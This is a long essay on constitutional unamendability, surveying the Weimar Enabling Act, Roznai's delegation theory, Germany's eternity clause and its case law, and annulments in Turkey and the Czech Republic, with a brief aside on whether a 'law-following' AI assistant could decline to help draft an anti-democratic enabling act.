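# Unamendable constitutional principles, judicial review of amendments, and militant democracy: limits inside the law and whether an AI could follow them

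## Why some constitutions limit their own amendment

Most constitutions contain a procedure for amending them, and some exempt certain parts from it. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, forbids amendments that affect human dignity or the democratic character of the state, however large the majority behind them. Related rules allow a court or another authority to ban a party, or bar a candidate, that would use power to end free elections. Both kinds of rules restrict what voters and their representatives may decide. Their defenders warn in particular that a movement could win power under the rules and then use the rules to make sure it never loses power.

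### Statutes, amendments and new constitutions

A statute is an ordinary law, which a legislature usually passes by simple majority and the next legislature can repeal the same way. A constitution ranks above statutes. It sets up the legislature, the government and the courts, divides powers among them and usually guarantees rights. An amendment changes the constitution by a procedure set out in the constitution itself, and the power to make such changes is called the amending power. In nearly every country, this procedure is harder than the one for statutes, with New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the few exceptions. Some countries require a two-thirds vote in parliament, while others require a referendum or the agreement of two successive parliaments with an election in between.

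In theory, making a new constitution is a different act from amending an existing one. Jurists call the power to make one the constituent power, and they usually place it with the people. The idea owes most to Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a writer of the French Revolution, who held that no existing constitution could bind a nation when it chose to make another. Parliaments, governments and courts, by contrast, have only the powers that the constitution gives them. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Roznai (2017) places the amending power between the two. He argues that it ranks above lawmaking because it can change the rules that bind the lawmaker, but that it is still a delegated power. He infers from this that it has limits even where the text mentions none.

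Judicial review is the power of a court to set aside a law that conflicts with the constitution. If the constitution allows a president two terms and parliament passes a statute allowing three, the court can strike the statute down. But a government with enough votes can then amend the article on terms, which removes the conflict. People have long debated whether unelected judges should have this power. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on unamendable provisions, recall that the debate often ended with the reassuring thought that the legislature keeps the last word, since it can amend the constitution or at least start the process.

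That reply is not available for amendment review, in which a court examines whether an amendment is itself valid. Garlicki and Roznai accept this and say that amendment review may need its own justification. They see less difficulty when a court checks only the procedure, because a defective vote is hard to present as the will of the people. Review is harder to justify when the vote was in order and the court objects to the amendment's content.

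### The Weimar constitution and the Enabling Act

The central example is Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919, the country's first republican constitution. According to the history site Brief History, Article 76 required at least two thirds of the members of the Reichstag, the parliament, to be present for an amendment, and two thirds to vote in favour. The article exempted no subject from amendment, so a large enough majority could change anything, including the provisions that made Germany a parliamentary democracy.

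On 23 March 1933, less than two months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the Reichstag passed the Law to Remedy the Distress of the People and the Reich, better known as the Enabling Act. *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reprints its five articles in English. Article 1 allowed the cabinet to enact laws, including the budget. Article 2 allowed those laws to deviate from the constitution, provided they did not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) or the powers of the president. Article 3 had the chancellor prepare the laws and exempted them from Articles 68 to 77 of the constitution, which contained the normal procedure for legislation. Those articles included the amendment rule, Article 76, so the cabinet could now depart from the constitution without following that rule. Article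 4 removed the need for parliament's consent to treaties. Article 5 set an expiry date of 1 April 1937, but the regime renewed the Act in 1937, 1939 and 1943, and it lasted until the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

Hitler lacked the two-thirds majority in the Reichstag that he needed to pass the Enabling Act. According to *Enabling Act Adopted*, from German History in Documents and Images, his coalition was 31 votes short even after the Communist deputies were illegally excluded. He got the missing votes mainly from the Centre Party, the party of political Catholicism. In the debate he claimed that the law did not amount to abolishing the Reichstag, since he would use his new authority only in emergencies. In his edition of the documents, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, Morsey (1992) concludes from the party's internal discussions that Hitler's promises impressed its 72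 deputies.

The government also used force. It kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats and detained them in camps, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Men of the SA and SS, the armed branches of the Nazi Party, stood in the chamber and surrounded the building. Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* interprets Hitler's offer to the deputies of a choice between war and peace as a veiled threat.

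The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against. According to a fact sheet by the Bundestag, today's German parliament, it would have had its two thirds even with the Communists present. If all 107 missing deputies had attended and voted no, the 444 votes would still have been 68.8 per cent of 645, 14 more than the 430 required. This supports the Act's legality less than it seems to, because in that full chamber the Act would have failed without the Centre's 72 votes. Hitler got those votes with assurances he did not keep, in a building full of armed men.

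The government claimed in the Act's opening formula that it met the requirements for altering the constitution, but the Bundestag's fact sheet still treats its compliance with Article 76 as an open question. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Supreme Court accepted the majority vote and overlooked the arrested deputies, and most judges at the time were so sure the process was legal that they could not see why the Nazis spoke of a revolution. Erich Schultze, one of the first Supreme Court judges to join the Nazi party, explained that "revolution" referred to Hitler's radical ideas and not to an overthrow of the existing order.

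This is lawful autocratization, the dismantling of democratic checks through formally legal steps. The legal form mattered in 1933 because a coup would have required every judge and official in Germany to choose a side, whereas the Enabling Act let them carry on as servants of the state and apply the new laws as they had applied the old ones. Otto Wels, who spoke for the Social Democrats, told the chamber that no Enabling Act could destroy "ideas that are eternal and indestructible" (translated in *Speech by the Social Democrat Otto Wels*). This was a moral claim, and Article 76 contained no text he could have used to make it a legal one.

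The lack of a substantive limit may not have been the only problem, though. The exclusion of elected deputies was a procedural defect, and a court that wanted to question the Act could have started there. The Supreme Court did not question it. Judges who would not use that procedural objection might well have ignored an unamendable clause too.

### Limits on content and limits on competitors

Constitutional designers have responded to the danger by restricting what an amendment may do or who may compete for the power to amend.

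Some constitutions limit the content of amendments through an eternity clause, a written provision that declares certain principles unamendable. The most famous is probably Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, which Garlicki and Roznai describe as written against the background of Weimar. Elsewhere, judges have found such limits without an explicit clause. The Indian basic structure doctrine holds that an amendment may not damage the constitution's essential features, and under the Colombian replacement test the power to amend does not include the power to substitute a different constitution. Courts in Bangladesh, Belize and Peru have also recognised a protected core. Had a rule of this kind applied in 1933, the size of the majority would not have mattered, because a law that hands all legislation to the cabinet, free of the constitution, clearly breaches a protected democratic core.

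Restrictions on competitors are called militant democracy, a term the German émigré jurist Karl Loewenstein introduced in the 1930s for restricting the political rights of those who would use them to abolish democracy. The usual methods are banning parties and disqualifying candidates. Against the Nazis, these would have had to work well before March 1933, while the party was still campaigning for votes. Acting that early is both the attraction of these methods and the main worry about them. Unlike a court reviewing the text of an amendment, a court that bans a party early enough to matter has to judge partly by what the party would do with power, and it takes an option away from voters on that basis.

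In 1933, the German government that threatened the constitution was itself excluding its competitors. The Communists won 81 seats in the election of 5 March, and within three weeks the government had shut their deputies out. It used emergency powers and arrests, which are very different from a trial before an independent court. Even so, a power to exclude enemies of the constitution is very useful to whoever decides who those enemies are.

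Content limits have different weaknesses. In *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015), Landau and Dixon observe that would-be autocrats often change the constitution's text to extend term limits or weaken courts, and that these changes are hard to reverse. But they argue that blocking amendments may push the same people to replace the constitution outright. A new text allows many coordinated changes at once, they note, and constitutional theory has mostly assumed that no legal limit applies to replacement. In practice, amending a constitution and replacing it can differ little. In 2011 the Hungarian governing party Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to adopt a whole new constitution through the ordinary amendment procedure.

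Garlicki and Roznai think that unamendability can protect a minimum core of democratic institutions, but they also have doubts about it. The doctrine may be of little use once a government has packed or captured the court that would apply it. A movement strong enough to write a new constitution can also include its own eternity clauses, which makes the old order harder to restore. It also works poorly against gradual erosion, in which a series of amendments seriously harms democracy though no single one does. The Enabling Act was an easy case by comparison, since it did nearly everything at once and in plain words.

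### How common unamendable provisions are

Limits on constitutional amendment are much older than the Weimar Republic. New Jersey's constitution of July 1776 required legislators to swear that they would never assent to repealing annual elections, trial by jury or the articles on religious freedom. Delaware's constitution, adopted that September, let the legislature amend it by a qualified majority, except for the declaration of rights and some other provisions. Europe's oldest such provision still in force is Norway's, from 1814, which forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit. In 1884 France made its republican form of government unamendable to prevent another restoration of the monarchy, and many countries later copied the clause.

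For most of this period such provisions were a minority taste. Roznai gives the share of constitutions that contained one, by the date of their adoption:

| Constitutions adopted in | Share with unamendable provisions |
|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 53% |

His full survey covers 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015, and 212 of them, a little over 28 per cent, contain or once contained an unamendable provision. Much of the growth after 1989 came from the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia, eleven of which adopted such clauses between 1991 and 2008. The German states had done much the same in the two years after the fall of Hitler.

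These counts cover only constitutional texts, so they leave out countries like India, where the limit comes from judges, and understate how many legal systems restrict amendment. They also overstate the protection of democracy, because a clause can shield anything its drafters choose. Albania made its republic unamendable in 1925. Three years later its president, Ahmet Zogu, declared himself king and brought in a new constitution that kept the ban on amendment but applied it to the monarchy. The counts also don't show whether any court will enforce the clauses.

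The same difficulty now arises for AI systems that take the law as their limit. Some researchers propose "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, whatever the person or body they work for wants. Suppose a head of government with a two-thirds majority asks such an assistant to draft a new Enabling Act, count the likely votes and prepare the decrees that would follow. Under a constitution like Weimar's, and with nobody under arrest, it is hard to find anything illegal in the request, so an assistant that refuses only what is illegal seems bound to help. Under the Basic Law the same amendment would be void, so the assistant might be able to refuse on legal grounds rather than because of its own political views. How far it can rely on those grounds depends on who decides whether an amendment is void, and on whether the head of government has already replaced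 them.

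## How an amendment passed correctly can still be void

A court that applies an eternity clause can point to the text. The text does not explain why a clause that drafters wrote decades ago should bind a supermajority today, though, and many constitutions have no such clause. The usual answer in both cases is an argument about delegation, which Roznai has worked out at book length. Its steps are:

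1. The people hold the constituent power, so only they can make or unmake a constitution.
2. In adopting a constitution, they give a narrower power, the amending power, to bodies that the constitution sets up.
3. A delegate may not use its power to destroy the document that gave it the power.
4. Some amendments would do exactly that, by removing principles on which the constitution rests.
5. Those amendments exceed the amending power, and are void however many votes they receive.

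Suppose the members of a club allow its committee to change the club's rules by a two-thirds vote. The committee then votes unanimously to serve for life and hold no more elections. It has followed the procedure correctly, but most members would still say they never gave it the power to do that. This would be harder to prove if the rule book let the committee change the rules without stating any limits.

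### From Sieyès to Roznai

Most of the premises come from Sieyès's *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), including the rule that no delegated power can change the terms of its own delegation.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, distinguished what the delegate may change from what it may not. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), he separated the constitution from constitutional laws. By the constitution he meant the basic political choices of the people who adopted it, which in 1919 included democracy and the republic. Constitutional laws are the individual articles, and some of their provisions, such as civil servants' right to see their personnel files, are in the document only because somebody wanted to protect them from the next majority. Schmitt argued that Article 76 of the Weimar constitution let the Reichstag change the articles but not the basic choices, so no two-thirds vote could lawfully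 turn Germany into an absolute monarchy. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary on the constitution, thought Article 76 set no limits on the content of amendments. The delegation argument was therefore available to German judges in 1933, but they did not use it.

Roznai calls the amending power a secondary constituent power because whoever holds it helps make the constitution, but only with delegated authority. He argues that even when a constitution states no limits on amendment, the holder may not remove its basic principles or change its identity. He does not list those principles. This is probably wise, since they differ between countries, but it gives courts a lot of discretion in deciding what they are.

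### Amendment and dismemberment

Premise 4 needs a way to tell a drastic amendment from one that destroys the constitution. In *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment*, Albert (2018) argues that some changes, which he calls dismemberments, are amendments in name only because their makers deliberately set out to repudiate the constitution's essential characteristics. Under his definitions, which Mendy (2026) quotes in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment and Re-enactment*, a true amendment keeps the constitution coherent with its earlier identity, rights and structure. A dismemberment remakes the identity, repeals or reworks a fundamental right, or tears down and rebuilds a central part of the structure. An amendment's length is a poor guide to which kind it is, since a single sentence giving the president office for life would end a republic.

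A dismemberment can strengthen or weaken democracy, depending on what it dismantles. Albert counts the amendments that followed the American Civil War, which ended slavery and promised equal protection, as a dismemberment of a constitution that had accommodated slavery. This makes it hard to go straight from premise 4 to premise 5, because the same reasoning would make those amendments void. One could reply that they brought the American constitution closer to its own principles, but then whether an amendment is void depends on which principles one calls essential, and protection for slavery was part of the bargain in 1787.

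Albert's default rule is that those who want to unmake a constitution should use the procedure their predecessors used to make it. He does not conclude that every dismemberment is void. For a parliament acting alone, the result may be much the same as under Roznai's theory, since it still cannot make the change by itself, but under Albert's rule the change remains legally possible.

### Whether every constitution has such limits

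Stone (2018), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, objects that Roznai's form of argument cannot prove that every amending power has substantive limits. She accepts that it shows unamendability is conceptually possible, so the phrase "unconstitutional constitutional amendment" is not a contradiction, but she denies that it shows unamendability follows necessarily from having a constitution.

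The gap seems to be in premise 2. The idea of delegation allows a people to delegate a wide power as well as a narrow one. Article 76 states no limits on what an amendment may change, which can be read as a decision to delegate a wide power.

Roznai could fall back on a presumption that, where the text is silent, the people did not authorize anyone to abolish their own role, just as the members of the club did not. This presumption is reasonable, but it is weaker than what Roznai wants, because clear words to the contrary would defeat it. Stone's objection therefore has little force in Germany, where the limit is in the text. It has more force in India and Colombia, where judges inferred the limit. They need an argument from their own constitution and its history, because a general theory of what constitutions are is not enough.

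The existence of a limit also doesn't show that a court should enforce it. France's republican form of government can't be amended, but Mendy notes that French law does not recognise the idea of a court holding an amendment unlawful.

### Judges against supermajorities

Roznai argues that courts should enforce the limits on amendments, because the holder of a delegated power should not judge the limits of that power. The democratic objection is that two thirds of an elected parliament, perhaps backed by a referendum, have a much better claim to speak for the people than judges do. The supermajority rule also already lets a minority of deputies block an amendment, and it is not obvious why judges would guard the constitution's core better than those deputies.

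Roznai replies that the court is holding the people's agent to the people's instructions, not overruling the people, and that the objection seems strong only to someone who equates democracy with majority rule. This reply works as long as the judges really are applying those instructions. Roznai admits that courts can also invoke unamendability selectively, as a trump card, and increase their own power over the other branches.

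Judges have done things that look very much like this. In 2003 Bulgaria's Constitutional Court blocked large parts of a judicial reform through a very broad and disputed reading of the constitution's protected provisions. Mendy recounts a stranger case from Bangladesh, where a 2014 amendment restored a clause from the original 1972 constitution on parliament's power to remove judges, and the Supreme Court declared the amendment unconstitutional. If the people put the clause there in 1972, it is hard to see how parliament exceeded its delegated power by putting it back. A defender of the ruling could say that the constitution's identity had changed in the meantime, but then the limit no longer comes from what the founders delegated. In both countries, the courts were also ruling on changes that affected judges.

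Any rule can be misapplied, so neither case refutes the delegation argument, but both count against assuming that a court's ruling expresses the people's will. Mendy also describes a milder design, in which parliament can amend most provisions by supermajority but must follow a harder procedure, often including a referendum, to change the basic features. A court then decides only which procedure applies, and a determined majority still has a legal way to change the basic features. The drawback is that a leader popular enough to win the referendum can change them too.

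### Repealing the clause first

Many unamendable clauses do not list themselves among the things they protect. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, for example, protects human dignity and democracy but not itself. A parliament might therefore try to pass two amendments. The first would delete the clause without touching any of the protected principles. The second could then abolish elections, because no clause would forbid it. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) discusses this manoeuvre as the theory of the double amendment, which the Brazilian jurist Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho openly defended. Portugal's parliament did something close to it in 1989, when it removed collective ownership of the main means of production from the constitution's list of unamendable principles and cleared the way for privatisation.

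Under the delegation argument, the first amendment, which removes the unamendable provision, is already void. If a homeowner authorises an agent to sell anything except the house, the agent has no authority to remove that exception. Roznai therefore treats unamendable provisions as themselves protected from amendment, even where the drafters did not say so.

Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and philosopher, reached a more radical conclusion from logic alone. Suber's *Self-Application* gives a simplified version of Ross's puzzle, presented here with example figures added. A constitution has an amending clause, AC.1, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets a condition K.1, say a two-thirds vote. Parliament uses a two-thirds vote to replace AC.1 with AC.2, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets K.2, say a three-quarters vote. If AC.2 gets its validity from AC.1,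 then AC.1 is a premise from which AC.2 follows. But the two rules contradict each other, since an amendment with 70 per cent of the vote is valid under AC.1 and invalid under AC.2. A consistent set of premises cannot yield a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so AC.2 must get its authority from somewhere else, or have none.

Ross also argued from meaning, as Clark summarises in *Self Amendment Paradox*. The amending article is part of the constitution whose amendment it governs, so it partly refers to itself. Ross held that a statement that refers to itself, wholly or partly, has no meaning. On this view, nobody can lawfully amend the article by the process it prescribes.

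If Ross were right, the double amendment would fail at its first step, at least where the prohibition counts as part of the amending rule. (da Silva keeps the two problems apart, and Ross was writing about changes to the procedure, not about the repeal of prohibitions.) But Ross's argument would also invalidate Denmark's 1953 change to its amending rule, which lowered the share of the electorate that must approve an amendment from 45 to 40 per cent, and Danish officials treat the new rule as law. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers a theory that fits this case better. He held that the ultimate rules of a legal system rest on officials' acceptance, which does not have to be a valid deduction from the previous rule. Unfortunately, this theory also makes the double amendment valid if officials accept it. An unamendable clause gets its protection from premise 3 and from judges who will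 apply it, and very little from logic. Drafters can at least save judges from having to resolve the problem by listing the clause itself among the things that nobody may amend.

### The dead hand and the new constitution

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that a constitution should lapse after 19 years. Unamendable clauses are the extreme case of what he objected to, because no majority of the living can overrule the dead founders. Part of the reply is that a clause protecting free elections preserves the next generation's ability to decide things, though clauses protecting a monarchy or an economic system do not. Roznai's main reply, which is more general, is that the limits bind only the amending body, which acts as the people's delegate. The people themselves can still change even the most basic principles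 by making a new constitution, so he avoids the term "eternity clause".

This reply makes the delegation argument much fairer but also much easier to evade. If the people can replace everything, anyone who can present a new constitution as the people's work escapes the limits on amendment. Mendy observes that entrenched clauses have no automatic protection when a whole constitution is re-enacted, although he thinks its spirit should survive. His example is the new constitution that The Gambia tried to adopt in 2020. The drafters changed "Sovereign Secular Republic" in the opening section to "Sovereign Republic", and the country divided over the removal of "Secular". The attempt failed, but not because of any rule against replacing basic principles.

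The best-known replacement succeeded. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 met to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could be altered only with every state's consent, but it wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had agreed. Americans who fear a "runaway convention" today have this precedent in mind. On the constitutional law blog Balkinization (2020), Albert discusses fellow constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson's suggestion that the United States could guard against one by adopting the Indian idea of basic features, which nobody could lawfully change without a "full-scale revolution". The delegation argument supports this up to a point, because a convention called under the existing constitution is still a delegate, but it doesn't help against a convention that claims to be the people.

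Premise 1 does not identify who may make that claim. A people can act only through some means, such as a convention, a referendum or a party that says it has a mandate. Schmitt's own career shows the danger of leaving this open. In 1928 he denied that two thirds of the Reichstag could abolish the republic. Five years later, after joining the Nazi party, he found that the people had abolished it. He described the March 1933 election, in which the party had won 44 per cent of the vote, as a plebiscite by which the German people had recognised Hitler as their leader, and he called the Enabling Act a provisional constitution.

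One can improve on Schmitt by looking at how the people supposedly acted. Roznai says that a constitution may lay down a procedure for its own replacement, but he regards that procedure as a vehicle for the constituent power, not the power itself. He also holds that the limits on an amending procedure should loosen as it comes to resemble a genuine decision by the people. This suggests checking whether voters knew they were choosing a constitution, whether its opponents could campaign, and whether its drafters were the ones who stood to gain. The election of March 1933 fails all three tests. The American founding does better, since the states elected special conventions to ratify the text, though enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote. Hungary's constitution of 2011 does badly, because Fidesz held no referendum on it. Its deputies had used the amendment procedure, so by premise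 3 they were acting as delegates, and calling the document new should have made no difference. But a court needs authority to say so, and once the new constitution is in force, the court has only the authority that constitution gives it.

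## Germany's eternity clause and other written limits

The three paragraphs of Article 79 of the Basic Law all make a repeat of 1933 harder. The current text is in Legislationline's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). Paragraph 1 allows amendments only by a law that expressly changes the constitution's wording, so a parliament that wants to let the cabinet ignore the constitution has to write this into the constitution. Paragraph 2 requires the votes of two thirds of all members of the Bundestag. Absent members count toward the total, so a government can't lower the threshold by locking up deputies. Paragraph 2 also requires two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit.

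Paragraph 3, the eternity clause, rules out amendments that affect the division of the country into Länder (states), the states' participation in principle in the legislative process, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20.

### What the clause covers

An amendment abolishing all sixteen states would be void, but the clause doesn't protect any particular state. Under Article 29, a federal law can merge states or redraw their borders if the voters affected approve. The minimum number of states is unclear, but it is more than one. The drafters had seen the dangers of centralisation under the Nazi regime, which abolished the state parliaments in January 1934, a year after Hitler became chancellor.

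The words "in principle" allow changes to how the states take part in federal lawmaking. Parliament can shorten the list of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent, as it did in 2006, but it can't exclude the states altogether.

Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and binds every branch of government to the basic rights that follow. The eternity clause protects only the principles in Articles 1 and 20, though readers often think it also covers the articles in between, which contain nearly all the basic rights. A two-thirds majority can therefore restrict rights such as free expression (Article 5) and assembly (Article 8), as long as it leaves dignity and the principles of Article 20 intact. Parliament sharply cut back the right to asylum in this way in 1993. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld that amendment in 1996 and added that parliament could have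 abolished the right entirely.

Article 20 describes Germany as a democratic and social federal state. All state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The constitution binds the legislature, and law and justice bind the executive and the courts.

Most of the rules by which German democracy operates can still be changed, however, because the clause protects principles and covers few institutions. The voting system is set mainly by ordinary statute. A two-thirds majority could probably lengthen the Bundestag's four-year term to five years, or perhaps six. A long enough extension would breach the principle of democracy, but nobody knows exactly how long that is. Germany also has no limit on how long a chancellor may serve, whereas Honduras tried to make its presidential term limit unamendable. A party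 that wanted to entrench itself could do a lot of damage without changing anything that Article 79(3) clearly protects.

### A new constitution and a right to resist

Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the Basic Law, which ceases to apply on the day a constitution they have freely adopted takes effect. The drafters of 1949 regarded the Basic Law as provisional because they were writing for half of a divided country. At reunification in 1990, the eastern states joined the existing order instead of using Article 146, and parliament kept the article in revised form.

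German jurists disagree about whether a constitution adopted under Article 146 would have to respect the eternity clause, Article 79(3). Some argue that it would, because the parliament that revised Article 146 was bound by the clause and could not release anyone else from it. Others reply that the people hold the constituent power and do not need parliament's permission. The Federal Constitutional Court left the question open in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon.

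Even on the second view, Article 146 requires that the new constitution be "freely" adopted. The method Hungary used in 2011 would not meet that requirement, so the Basic Law would legally remain in force. But Article 146 does not specify who drafts the new text, who calls the vote or what majority is needed. A government that controlled the referendum could exploit those gaps.

Article 20(4) gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. The right applies against the government as well as against a general attempting a coup. The attack must be on the order as a whole, so a single unconstitutional law is not enough, and the courts must no longer be able to help. Parliament added this right in 1968 together with new emergency powers, partly to reassure people who feared those powers.

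The right to resist in Article 20(4) is a strange one to write into a constitution, because no court will honour it if a coup succeeds. If the coup fails, the right mainly serves as a defence for people who broke ordinary laws while resisting. The Basic Law lists it among the rights that can support a complaint to the Constitutional Court, but it applies only when no other remedy is available, and someone who can still get help from that court has one. Complainants in the Lisbon case invoked the right, and the Court rejected that part of their complaint for this reason. Most commentators think the eternity clause does not cover Article 20(4), since the parliament of 1968 had no power to add to the list of what later parliaments may not change.

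### Wiretaps, bugged homes and the Treaty of Lisbon

The first big test of the eternity clause came from the same 1968 package. Parliament had amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The amendment allowed a statute to keep surveillance secret from the person concerned, and to replace access to the courts with review by a body appointed by parliament, if the surveillance served to protect the state or the free democratic basic order. The state government of Hesse challenged the amendment, and judges and lawyers from Mannheim brought complaints. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's wiretapping judgment (1970), Hesse based its challenge on human dignity, the separation of powers and the rule of law, which in its view required legal protection without gaps.

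The Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority read Article 79(3) as a ban on abandoning the protected principles, for instance to give a totalitarian regime a legal form, but held that parliament may modify a principle for a special situation if it has good reasons. The majority also denied that Article 20 contains everything associated with the rule of law, such as the fullest possible access to courts. It then read the amendment narrowly, as requiring the authorities to tell the person about the surveillance afterwards, once doing so no longer endangers its purpose. The accompanying statute had excluded notification even in that case, so the Court declared that part void. It rejected the rest of the complaints. The European Court of Human Rights recounts this outcome in its later judgment in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), where it found no breach of the European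 Convention.

Three judges used a newly created right to publish dissents. One of them, the German weekly Jungle World notes, was Fabian von Schlabrendorff, one of the few survivors of the July 1944 plot against Hitler. In their dissenting opinion, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) argue that the amendment is void and that the majority should not have saved it by interpretation. Courts often save a doubtful statute by choosing a reading that fits the constitution. The dissenters thought this method did not apply here, because the issue was whether the new constitutional provision was valid at all, and its wording plainly allowed the authorities never to tell the person.

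Their objection seems right to me as a reading of the text, but the majority's approach gave citizens most of the notification they wanted and avoided striking down an amendment that two thirds of parliament had passed. The drawback is that if judges can supply the missing safeguards themselves, the eternity clause will hardly ever invalidate an amendment.

The Court used the same approach in March 2004. Six years earlier, parliament had amended Article 13 to let the police bug homes in cases of especially serious crime, normally on the order of three judges. The complainants included Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had resigned as justice minister over the plan. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, they challenged both the amendment itself and the provisions of the Code of Criminal Procedure that implemented it. The Court held that dignity requires an absolutely protected core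 of private life, which includes intimate conversations with close family. The police must stop listening when their surveillance intrudes on this core, and they may not use any recording of it. The Court found the amendment compatible with Article 79(3) when read with these limits, but held that much of the implementing statute violated the Basic Law.

In the same judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that Article 19(2), which forbids any encroachment on the essence of a basic right, binds only the ordinary legislature. The limits on amendments are therefore much narrower than those on ordinary laws. Two judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented and would have declared the amendment itself void. Like the dissenters of 1970, they objected to saving an amendment by adding restrictions that were not in its text.

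The Lisbon judgment of June 2009 concerned a treaty that expanded the powers of the European Union. Article 23 of the Basic Law makes such treaties subject to the eternity clause when they change the constitution's content. The complainants argued that if the EU made every important decision, a vote for the Bundestag would count for little. The Court approved the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying statute for giving parliament too little say in later transfers of power. It also held that Germany must keep enough room to make its own decisions on matters such as criminal law, military force, budgets and education. Joining a European federal state would require a new constitution under Article 146. Garlicki and Roznai caution that such cases are weaker evidence about amendment review than they seem, because a treaty ranks below the constitution and courts have more freedom to review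 it.

The Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), although parliament has passed more than sixty amending laws. The clause may deter people from proposing bad amendments. It could also be that German parties, which have nearly always needed each other to reach two thirds, never wanted to abolish democracy. The record doesn't show how the Court would react to an amendment that openly attacked elections.

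### Protecting the Court itself

For most of the Court's history, ordinary statute set its structure, including the number of judges and their terms, so a simple majority could have changed them. The Basic Law required the Bundestag and the Bundesrat to elect half the judges each, but it did not fix either detail. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group gave the example of anti-democrats in government adding a senate (a chamber of the Court) and filling it with their cronies. Such a government would not have needed to amend Article 79(3), because it could have appointed the judges who interpret it.

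Parliament closed much of this gap in December 2024. The Bundestag's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), moved the main rules on the Court into the Basic Law. The Basic Law now sets two senates of eight judges each, twelve-year terms, a retirement age of 68 and a ban on re-election. It also guarantees the Court's independence and its control over its own rules of procedure, and binds all other authorities to its decisions. The sponsors pointed to attacks on constitutional courts in other European countries. Schlumberger and Švedkauskas (2026), in *AfD*, report that the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, also had the far-right Alternative for Germany in mind. The Court said in a press release that it had no objection to the changes (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024).

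The rule that the Court's judges need a two-thirds vote to be elected is still in ordinary statute, so a simple majority could repeal it and then fill vacancies alone, at least in the chamber it controls. Schlumberger and Švedkauskas therefore overstate the protection when they write that any future change to the Court will need two-thirds majorities. According to Schneider's submission to the Bundestag, the Court saw understandable arguments for and against entrenching the rule. One argument against is that entrenchment would also protect the power of a hostile third to block every appointment. To deal with blockades, the reform allows a statute to transfer the election to the other chamber if the first fails to elect anyone in time. Sauer, who also advised the Bundestag, would have put both the two-thirds rule and this substitute procedure into the Basic Law.

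The new protections can also be amended. The bill's explanatory notes cite Article 79(3) as the reason a simple majority can no longer change them, apparently a mistake for Article 79(2), which contains the two-thirds rule. A party with two thirds of the votes in both chambers could still enlarge the Court or shorten the judges' terms. Judges could try to stop it by arguing that the rule of law requires an independent constitutional court, but after the Court's 1970 ruling it is uncertain how much judicial protection Article 20 contains.

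### Annulments in Turkey and the Czech Republic

Unlike the German court, two others have annulled amendments under written clauses, though neither amendment looked like a step towards dictatorship.

Turkey's 1982 constitution makes its first three articles unamendable, including the description of the republic as democratic and secular, and forbids even proposing to amend them. But it limits the Constitutional Court's review of amendments to form, meaning whether the proposal and the final vote had the required majorities and whether parliament respected the ban on rushed debate. In February 2008, 411 of the 550 deputies voted for changes meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. The new wording, which didn't mention headscarves, required equal treatment in public services and forbade excluding anyone from higher education except on grounds written in law.

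In June the Court annulled the changes by nine votes to two. It reasoned that an amendment needs a valid proposal, and that nobody can validly propose to change the protected articles. To check the form of a proposal, the judges therefore had to check whether its content undermined those articles, even indirectly. They found this one undermined secularism.

This argument has some merit, because without any review of content the unamendable articles would depend on parliament's goodwill. But the constitution limits the Court to reviewing form, which it defines precisely, and the Court's reasoning removes almost all of that limit. The ruling is also hard to defend as protection of democracy, because the amendment would have let more adults attend university. Turkish universities began admitting students in headscarves within a few years anyway. Garlicki and Roznai cite the Turkish jurist Ergun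 Özbudun's finding that the Court later became much more restrained, even towards highly controversial amendments, as the governing party gained control of the judiciary.

In 2009, after the Czech government had lost its majority and the opposition couldn't form a new government, the main parties agreed to hold early elections. Parliament passed a one-off constitutional act shortening its own term, as it had in 1998. A deputy, Miloš Melčák, complained to the Constitutional Court. *The Eternity Clause* (Preuss, 2019) reports that the Court surprised everyone by annulling both the act and the president's decision to call the election.

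The Court relied on Article 9 of the Czech constitution, which allows parliament to supplement or amend the constitution but forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. In the Court's view, laws must be general, and the power to amend the constitution does not include setting it aside once for convenience. The Court said that parliament likewise could not use a constitutional act to sentence particular people for particular deeds.

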